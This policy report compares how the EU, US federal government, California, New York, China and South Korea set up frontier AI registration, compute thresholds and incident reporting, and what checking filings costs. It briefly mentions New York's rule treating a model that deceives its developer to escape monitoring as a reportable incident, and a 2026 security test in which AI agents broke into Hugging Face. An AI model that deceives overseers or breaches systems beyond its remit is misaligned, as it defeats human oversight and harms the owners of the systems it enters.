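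The EU can change its compute threshold fairly quickly. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes, the Commission can do so through a delegated act, without full approval by Parliament. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If g is between 3 and 6, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 in six months, so the waiting period alone would not make a well-chosen threshold useless.

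Choosing the number is harder, because the Act contains grounds for both raising and lowering it. The Act defines the models it targets as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Heim and Koessler take this to mean a moving frontier, which would require the Commission to raise the threshold over time. But the article that lets the Commission amend the threshold mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it. The article also mentions hardware efficiency, which changes how many companies can afford a large training run but not what the resulting model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically, and that the Act contains no formula for adjusting it automatically. The threshold was still 10^25 when Ansari compared the three sets of rules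 in September 2026.

California's procedure is slower. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. An ordinary bill normally takes effect on 1 January after it passes, so a January recommendation would usually take a year to become law. By then, at g = 3, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by two-thirds. Heim and Koessler want regulators to check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs changing. The US order came closer because it let the Secretary of Commerce revise the technical conditions without Congress, but that power ended with the order.

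A threshold that moves automatically avoids this delay. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the 2025 forecast suggests it would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models, so an agency could plan its staffing. The drawback is that the rule would stop covering new models that only match older capabilities. If compute budgets grow fourfold a year and g is 3, the threshold rises fourfold each year while the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold, so the ratio between them grows 12-fold in one year and 144-fold in two.

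A company cannot tell whether its training run is within a factor of ten of the largest one unless someone publishes the size of the largest run, which a rival may regard as a trade secret. The authority would have to announce the current threshold, and it could do so only if it knew the size of the largest run in any country.

Hooker proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, and using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. The index would be harder to manipulate by changing one measure. But the authority needs data on models below the threshold to calculate the percentile, and the release of many small models would move the threshold even if the frontier hadn't changed.

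Capability tests can correct a compute threshold in individual cases. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and this works well because the developer brings the evidence. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold under the stricter duties, on grounds that include its capabilities and number of users. In practice, this works only if officials already know the model exists and have staff who can evaluate it. A low threshold therefore makes more sense for a register, even if it adds some unnecessary entries, with capability tests kept for heavier duties.

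Revenue is the easiest of these tests to check, since companies already keep accounts. California's heavier duties apply only to frontier model developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares small companies the cost of those duties, but revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. A well-funded company that trained a powerful model and sold nothing would avoid the duties until its revenue passed the threshold.

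## How long has the United States taken to set up reporting and registration?

The federal government began collecting information on frontier models within three months after President Biden ordered it to. It had not made the collection permanent when President Trump revoked the order a year later. New York's register of frontier developers will have taken 22 months from the first bill to the filing deadline. California has no register, but developers there have had to report serious incidents since January 2026.

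### A survey in three months

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. The department summarised the order's demands in the Federal Register (2024). A company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model", or intended to, had to report:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from attack;
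- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what the company did in response;
- anything else that bore on the model's safety and reliability or on national security.

The order's reporting requirement covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

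Anyone who acquired, built or held a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running at 40% of that speed, a cluster at the threshold would need 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Officials could therefore have used the cluster reports to identify who could train a model above the main threshold in about a month. A developer could have avoided the cluster duty by using half as many chips for twice as long, but would still have had to report the training run.

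Commerce could move quickly because it didn't need a new statute. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. The act already made it a crime to wilfully refuse to answer, so setting up the survey took about three months. Major AI developers and compute providers had sent initial responses by September, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

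The survey went only to companies that the bureau had identified, so it could not reveal a developer the bureau had missed. It also covered only one point in time, while the leading model changes about every seven weeks at the pace Epoch AI measured. The act keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how complete they were.

### The quarterly rule that Commerce never finished

To get regular updates, Commerce needed a rule. It announced one on 9 September 2024 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) and published the text two days later. The process would have run as follows:

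1. Every quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company emails the bureau if it has carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or plans to do either in the next six months.
2. The bureau sends questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. The company has 14 days to complete an unfinished answer and seven days to reply to a request for clarification.
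4. A company with nothing further to report confirms this for seven quarters in a row, and can then stop.

A company that knew in April about a training run planned for September would have reported it almost five months ahead. A company that decided on a run on 16 April and started it in May could have waited until 15 July to report it, and might not have given detailed answers until mid-August. Even so, officials would usually have heard of a model well before its release, the point at which McKernon and colleagues' proposed registry would have required an entry.

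The draft also specified some counting details that Hooker found missing from earlier rules. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and defined training to include both pre-training and fine-tuning. Commerce also used its power to update the technical conditions, raising the network speed that defines a large cluster from the order's 100 gigabits per second to 300.

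The rule would have covered very few companies. The bureau said in the Federal Register notice that it believed between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that it expected new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on their reports. The department used much of the notice to explain why the armed forces and their suppliers need to know about AI models. It had to make that argument because it was using a defence statute, and companies could have contested it in court.

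Comments closed on 11 October 2024. The rule was still unfinished in November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. If Commerce had finished the rule in time for the 15 January filing date, companies would have filed once before the revocation.

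The order was in force for 448 days. Commerce took 88 days to issue the survey and another 229 to publish a draft rule, which was still unfinished when the order ended 131 days later. A final rule would have been harder to undo than the order, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal and take comments on it. The drafting time therefore mattered more than it would have under a government that wanted to keep the duty.

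### Cloud customers

Commerce also tried to learn about foreign developers through the American companies that rent them computing power. On January 19, 2021, Trump ordered the department to make cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities, mainly to stop hackers from renting American servers anonymously. Biden's order added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

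The Commerce Department published a proposed rule covering both duties on 29 January 2024. It had taken three years to propose the identity check, but about three months to propose the AI report after Biden's order set a deadline. Comments closed at the end of April, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order. The revocation removed the instruction on AI reports but left Trump's 2021 order in place.

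Commerce has since used export controls to address rented computing power. On 16 November 2026 it issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Agencies can usually put an interim rule into effect before they consider comments, which saves months. But controlling who may rent chips is different from requiring regular reports on who is training what.

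### California's second attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance every year and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

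Wiener introduced a lighter bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It leaves out the vetoed bill's yearly outside audits and shutdown requirement.

SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information on their own websites. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large ones must send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers don't have to register themselves or their models, so the office has no official list it could use to spot a missing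 report.

SB 53 took about 12 months to go from introduction to its first enforceable duties. California took almost 23 months if you count from the introduction of SB 1047. The veto of SB 1047 delayed the state by about a year, and SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have.

### New York's register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a bill in March 2025. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the later dates. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating a chapter amendment, a second bill that rewrites a law the governor has just approved. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

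Hochul's signing memorandum said the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Another law firm, Davis Polk, says she approved the bill on the condition that the amendment pass. The amendment brought New York's law close to California's. It replaced a test based on the cost of compute with the same $500 million revenue test and lowered the penalties. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes that the earlier text also covered models distilled from larger ones. The amended definition of a frontier model excludes them unless their own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

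The amendment also created the office within the state's Department of Financial Services that runs the register. Under the amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must also pay a share of the office's costs. The ban resembles one that Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023, but New York does not require customers to check that a developer has registered.

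The statement contains little about AI. The developer gives its names, addresses, major owners and three people whom officials can contact. It renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model changes owners. A developer could therefore release several new models without changing its statement. The statement covers only the first item in McKernon and colleagues' proposed entry, the developer's identity and contact details.

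The act doesn't expressly require developers to tell the office how much compute they used, even though compute determines whether they are covered. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises companies to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, but only for their own records. The office could require developers to report compute without a new statute, since the disclosure statement must contain all the information the office requires.

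Officials will learn more from the act's other duties. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Officials could learn this way about models such as the one Anthropic used for months without releasing it. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

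Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving selected partners early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, would probably count as deployment in New York, although nobody has tested the definition.

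New York spent most of 2026 preparing for registration. In July, EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium* still described the governor as "creating" the new office, DIGIT. By September the state had announced that registration would begin in November, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The portal opened on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The state can act against those that fail to register, but a spokesperson would not explain how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

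Illinois has followed with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its duties as similar to those in California and New York, plus independent safety audits. The audits begin a year later, in 2028.

### Where the time went

| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | First filing | First possible penalty | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal survey | October 2023 | January 2024 | 2024 | 2024 | About 3 months |
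| Federal quarterly rule | September 2024 | Not before the order's revocation | None | None | Unfinished |
| Federal cloud customer rule | January 2024 | Not before the order's revocation | None | None | Unfinished |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | None | None | None |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | From January 2026 | January 2026 | 12 months |
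| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | From November 2026, due by 1 January 2027 | January 2027 | 22 months |

The federal attempt was slowest at writing rules, and a change of president ended it. California's governor vetoed the state's first bill, but the second passed in under nine months and took effect three months later. California had less to set up because companies publish much of the information on their own websites and an existing office receives the rest.

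New York took about nine months to turn the bill into a signed law and another three to amend it. It then took seven and a half months to open the portal and gave developers seven more weeks to use it. The amendment delayed the office's final instructions until late March but did not delay the start, because the agreed date was already 1 January 2027 when Hochul signed the original bill.

Setting up a register may not have to take 22 months. The original bill did not provide for the office, and the register was added by an amendment introduced in January 2026. Counted from then, New York will have set up its register in just under 12 months. That is probably the better estimate for a state that already agrees on what it wants, while 22 months is more realistic for one that still has to negotiate.

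Either period is long compared with the measures of AI progress above. In 22 months, the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows about ninefold if it doubles every seven months, and about 45-fold if it doubles every four months.

### Federal law in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to register or to report large training runs. Much of the debate in Washington has been about whether federal law should preempt (override) the state laws. The Senate had earlier voted 99 to 1 against a broad override, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

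In December 2025, Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order that told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so New York kept preparing its register. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act instead. Its blueprint said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

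Large technology companies have lobbied for a single national standard, arguing that different rules in each state raise costs and slow American developers. Supporters in Congress add that slowing them would help China. Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress stalled. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls restricting the states' power to act "a generational mistake" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

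The existing frontier laws so far offer little support for the companies' argument. California and New York require identical safety frameworks and model reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline would also meet California's 15-day one. New York's office can accept incident reports made under an equally strict federal rule if it receives copies. Illinois' audits are a larger difference, and the burden would grow if many more states wrote their own laws. Waiting also makes a federal override harder to agree on, because each new state law adds rules for Congress to reconcile.

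Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a federal AI law in June 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that they divided it into 11 bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety provisions became a separate measure, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and submit to independent review. In September it was still waiting for a committee hearing, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

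Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. That could end New York's register soon after it opened, and officials would temporarily lose its filings unless a federal replacement was ready. Trahan has since been reworking the bill to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

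On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It needed no legislation or rule-writing, so it took far less time than any of the laws. But a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, and no agency can use it to demand a filing.

The FRONTIER Act lapses if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and Trump can veto what they pass. A federal register first proposed in January 2027 would open in November 2028 if it took 22 months, as New York's did.

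## How long have the European Union, China and South Korea taken?

New York took 22 months, longer than China but less time than the European Union. China turned a draft rule on generative AI into a binding one in about four months. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and could first punish developers of large models in August 2026. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year.

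### The EU rewrites its law

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws and enforces many of them, published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The proposal graded AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring or policing. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which fit this scheme badly because they have no single intended use.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The member states' governments settled their position on the Act six days later and left most of the detail on general-purpose systems to a later measure. The European Parliament went further in June 2023. Its version would have created a true model register, an EU database in which developers entered each foundation model (a large model that other companies can build on) with a description of the computing power and time used to train it.

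France, Germany and Italy objected in the autumn of 2023 and argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct. In December the negotiators compromised, dropping the database entry for foundation models and agreeing that developers would notify the Commission of models above a compute threshold. Algolia's *AI Act*, an unofficial copy of the agreement, shows how late these rules were added. They are Articles 52a and 52b, in an extra Title VIIIa inserted between existing articles.

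The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Developers whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance, according to the Commission.

The EU took 63 months to set up its system, counting from the original proposal for the AI Act. For frontier models, a fairer starting point is June 2023, when Parliament adopted the first separate duties for them. Counting from then, set-up took about 38 months. Negotiations took six of those months, and final drafting, votes and publication took another eight. The remaining 24 were waiting periods that the legislators wrote into the Act.

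### What Article 52 requires

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The steps that follow appear in the European Commission's *Article 52*:

1. The developer notifies the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will.
2. The developer can attach arguments that this particular model poses no systemic risk. If they are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the stricter duties apply.
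3. The Commission can designate other models itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can also designate a model whose developer should have sent a notice and didn't.
4. The developer of a model that the Commission designated on its own initiative or after an alert can ask it to reconsider after six months, but only with new reasons.
5. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

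The two-week deadline gives the Commission notice early in a training run. A cluster that sustains 10^19 FLOP per second would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and would pass 10^25 after about 12 days. A developer that counted two weeks from then would notify the Commission around day 26, with three months of training left. Since companies plan such runs in advance, they should usually know even sooner that they will pass 10^25. New York and California, by contrast, ask for a model report only when the developer deploys the model.

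The notice only has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which is far less than McKernon and colleagues wanted in a register entry. The Act's duties apply to developers that place models on the EU market, so a company could probably use a model internally outside Europe for months without notifying anyone. The European Commission says developers file notices through EU SEND, a secure document platform. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a developer's arguments.

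The public list would be the nearest European equivalent to a register of frontier models, but it is unclear whether it exists. Article 52 sets no date for publishing it. The Commission's pages on the procedure and on its new powers neither point to a list nor give the number of models that developers have notified. Without a list, business customers cannot look up a model, and researchers cannot check whether one is missing.

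### A year of duties without penalties

Between August 2025 and August 2026, developers had to obey rules that the European Commission could not enforce. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, spent the year receiving information from developers and discussing compliance with them, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It also built the structures and skills it would need to investigate companies.

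In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller companies had been forthcoming, while larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The official's examples of this information included a summary of training data, which the Act already required. The AI Office was still waiting for its powers, so it had some reason to complain, but its later actions are consistent with what the official said. According to Mondaq, some of its first requests for information went to companies that had published no such summary and had stayed out of the informal discussions. Some of these companies may not have broken any rule yet, because the Act gave older models until 2027 to comply.

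In July 2026, weeks before the EU's AI Act enforcement powers began, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a complaint from the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, that Europe's response "has been silence". Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates, in a link to its earlier coverage, that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. These accounts can both be true if the blog post came before the notification.

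### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained the power. Mätzler, who is well placed to know because he represents companies that supply general-purpose AI models, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right for all the requests, because a Commission spokesman had said by 26 August that more than 30 companies had been sent them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

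The Commission sent questions about safety to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 companies, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the second group alone, but Virkkunen's numbers fit the Commission's total better. The safety questions covered security, evaluation by independent outsiders and the monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate models, because the models had become harder to assess.

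The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). This matters for a register because the AI Office wrote to developers on three continents without waiting for them to come forward. The Act had taken years to grant the Office this power, but the Office used it just over three weeks after gaining it. The Commission may follow the requests with a formal investigation, and a company that ignores a request risks a fine.

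### Asking developers for forecasts

Under Article 52, a developer notifies the Commission of a model that it is training or has decided to train. The EU's Code of Practice includes an earlier step. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and other groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began.

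Each company that signs the code's safety and security chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risks. The framework divides a risk into tiers, for instance by how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Under Measure 1.1, the company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on forecasts made with other developers, but the company has to explain its assumptions.

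Suppose a company's best model has reached the second of three cyberattack tiers, and the company tells the AI Office that it expects to reach the third between March and September 2027. The office could start hiring evaluators and preparing tests before the company sends a notice about the third-tier model. An authority that needs a year to recruit specialists gains more from that warning than from a faster filing form.

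Companies define the tiers in their forecasts themselves, and a vague range of dates is hard to prove wrong. The code requires a full review of the framework only once a year unless something prompts an earlier one, so a forecast can be out of date for months. Coverage also depends on who signs. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to Soares, and X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the forecasting measure. Meta did not sign. Still, officials can compare a poor forecast with what happened and ask the company why it was wrong.

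### The parts that ran late

The duties for general-purpose models started on their planned dates partly because one central office enforces them. Other parts of the Act depend on national authorities and technical standards, and these ran late.

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to tell the European Commission which authority would be its single point of contact. Only 8 of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高. At the end of July, the Commission was still reminding governments to appoint and fund their authorities (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

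The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed a delay because the standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The amendment was in the official text by 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline.

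This postponement delays the EU's other register, a database in which developers must enter high-risk systems before selling them, but it does not affect the notification duty for frontier models. A company can calculate whether its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP without a finished European standard, but it needs much more explanation to follow a duty to manage risks well.

### China's two registers

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft rule on recommendation algorithms on 27 August 2021. The final version took effect six months later, on 1 March 2022. It covers algorithms that select, rank, filter or generate what people see online, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

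A company has ten working days after starting such a service to file the algorithm's name, type and field of use, a self-assessment and a summary for the public. The regulator then has 30 working days to issue a registration number or explain why the filing is incomplete. In August 2022, less than a year after the first draft of the rules, the regulator published its first list, which covered 30 algorithms from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

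The rule on generative AI took even less time. The regulator published a draft on 11 April 2023, took comments until 10 May and issued the final measures with six other agencies in July. The measures took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft. On 31 August Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the general public with official approval.

For a generative service, the company files much more than an algorithm entry:

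- a safety assessment of the service;
- information about where its training data came from and how people labelled it;
- a list of keywords that the service blocks;
- a set of test questions, including ones that the model should refuse to answer.

The provincial office of the regulator reviews these papers and tests the service before the national office decides. The measures set no deadline for the decision, and companies commonly wait several months. Chinese law calls this a filing, but it works much like a licence, because a company that needs one cannot open its service to the public without it. An app that merely uses an approved model can go through a shorter local registration.

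According to the regulator's notices, 302 generative services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and 346 by the end of March 2025. These counts are more than a year and a half old, so the current total is probably much higher.

Neither Chinese register uses a compute threshold. Both cover services offered to the public, so a chatbot remains covered even if more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed to train it. But a company could train a model with far more than 10^26 FLOP and use it internally without filing under either rule. Much of the review concerns the service's output, including political content that the state forbids. Even with a complete register, officials could therefore know little about who is training the largest models, though they may learn this in other ways.

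### South Korea passes the law before the number

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The Act merged 19 bills, the first introduced in mid-2024, after earlier bills had lapsed with the previous Assembly. It took effect on 22 January 2026.

The Act requires developers of AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It left the amount to a decree, so the Assembly could pass the law without settling the number. The government's draft decree, published in autumn 2025, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and be capable of serious, widespread effects on people's lives, safety or rights.

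When the Act took effect, officials reportedly said that no existing model met all these conditions. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 had passed 10^26 FLOP almost a year earlier, so either the extra conditions excluded it or the ministry lacked a reliable count. Each company first decides for itself whether the Korean duty covers it. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country, so the ministry has at least a local contact for questions.

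The ministry promised not to fine companies for at least the first year, so that they could learn the rules. Set-up will therefore last until January 2027 at the earliest, about two and a half years after the first of the merged bills. The EU also allowed a year without penalties, but wrote it into the law, while South Korea's ministry chose its own grace period and could extend it.

### What governments gave up for speed

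| Rule | First formal proposal | Duties began | First possible penalty | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for large models | June 2023 | August 2025 | August 2026 | About 38 months |
| China, recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | March 2022 | 6 months |
| China, generative AI services | April 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Mid-2024 | January 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | At least 31 months |

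If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, the slower of METR's rates, it grows about 1.5-fold in four months and 43-fold in 38 months. China's advantage on this measure is very large, but it comes partly from practices that a democracy would not want to copy.

None of the three gave supervision of AI companies to an agency independent of the executive. The Chinese regulator wrote both rules without a vote in the legislature, decides which services may open and punishes companies that break the rules. Companies have little chance of defeating it in court. In the EU, legislators set the threshold and companies can challenge the Commission's fines before European judges, but the AI Office is part of the Commission. South Korea's ministry promotes the AI industry that it supervises.

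Consultation explains less of the difference. China took comments on its draft for a month in 2023 and made substantive changes. The draft would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data, while the final measures required them to take effective steps to improve it and exempted research and internal use. A longer consultation might have revealed more problems, but the EU's process took much longer and its standards still were not ready at the end.

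China gave up more precision. "Influence on public opinion" can describe almost any popular online service, so companies had to rely on officials to tell them whether they were covered. Detailed technical requirements for generative services came out in February 2024, six months after the duty began. South Korea also left the details until later, but it finished its decree before the Act took effect. Officials can add precision later if the first duty is a short filing, but waiting is riskier when a vague rule decides whether a company may release its product.

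China also moved quickly because it built on its existing algorithm register, an approach that is easier to copy. By 2023 the regulator already had a filing system, staff and a legal model from that register, so it could add generative AI without starting again. California similarly saved time by sending incident reports to an existing office.

The EU could have cut its set-up time from 38 months to 26, without weakening developers' duties, by starting the Commission's powers when those duties began in August 2025. The AI Office was still preparing to use those powers, so early enforcement would probably have been patchy. But for that year it could have demanded information about the most advanced models instead of having to rely on companies' cooperation.

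## What does it cost to check filings and find developers who do not file?

An authority needs staff to use its legal powers. Developers spend time on filings, officials read and check them, and someone has to look for developers that never filed. Governments have published an estimate of the developers' time and some staff numbers, but very little about that search.

### What developers spend

The US Commerce Department estimated that its quarterly reporting rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, the upper end of its estimate, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or a little over eight weeks of one person's time. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $50,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler gave as the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

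This estimate comes from the agency that wanted the rule, and it leaves out the damage a leak could do. In the Federal Register, the department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. If a rival obtained a company's training plans, the company could lose far more than it spends on the paperwork.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects. That seems unlikely at 10^26 FLOP, since any project that can afford a training run of that size can also cover the cost of filing. The objection would be stronger if officials lowered the threshold as algorithms became more efficient.

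New York's paperwork may cost developers less than reimbursing the state for running the office. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the RAISE Act. If ten large developers split the full amount equally, each would owe about $1 million, roughly 20 times the paperwork estimate above.

### What officials spend

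The EU's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38. If each person costs €150,000 a year, including overheads, those two teams cost about €11 million a year.

In August the office sent questions to more than 30 companies, so it had about one compliance worker for each. It had nearly four safety specialists for each of the ten or so companies with the most advanced models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the office should focus on those companies because its resources are so limited. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, but the positions depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

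New York began with much less. Governor Hochul proposed its office, DIGIT, on 13 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount*, 2026). On 21 September, she announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The registration portal opened seven weeks later.

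When DIGIT started, staff elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services had already been working on the law, and WRFA reported in September that more full-time staff would follow. If the whole $10.4 million went on pay, at an assumed $200,000 a person, it would cover about 50 people for a year. Some of the money will go on computer systems, so the actual number will be lower.

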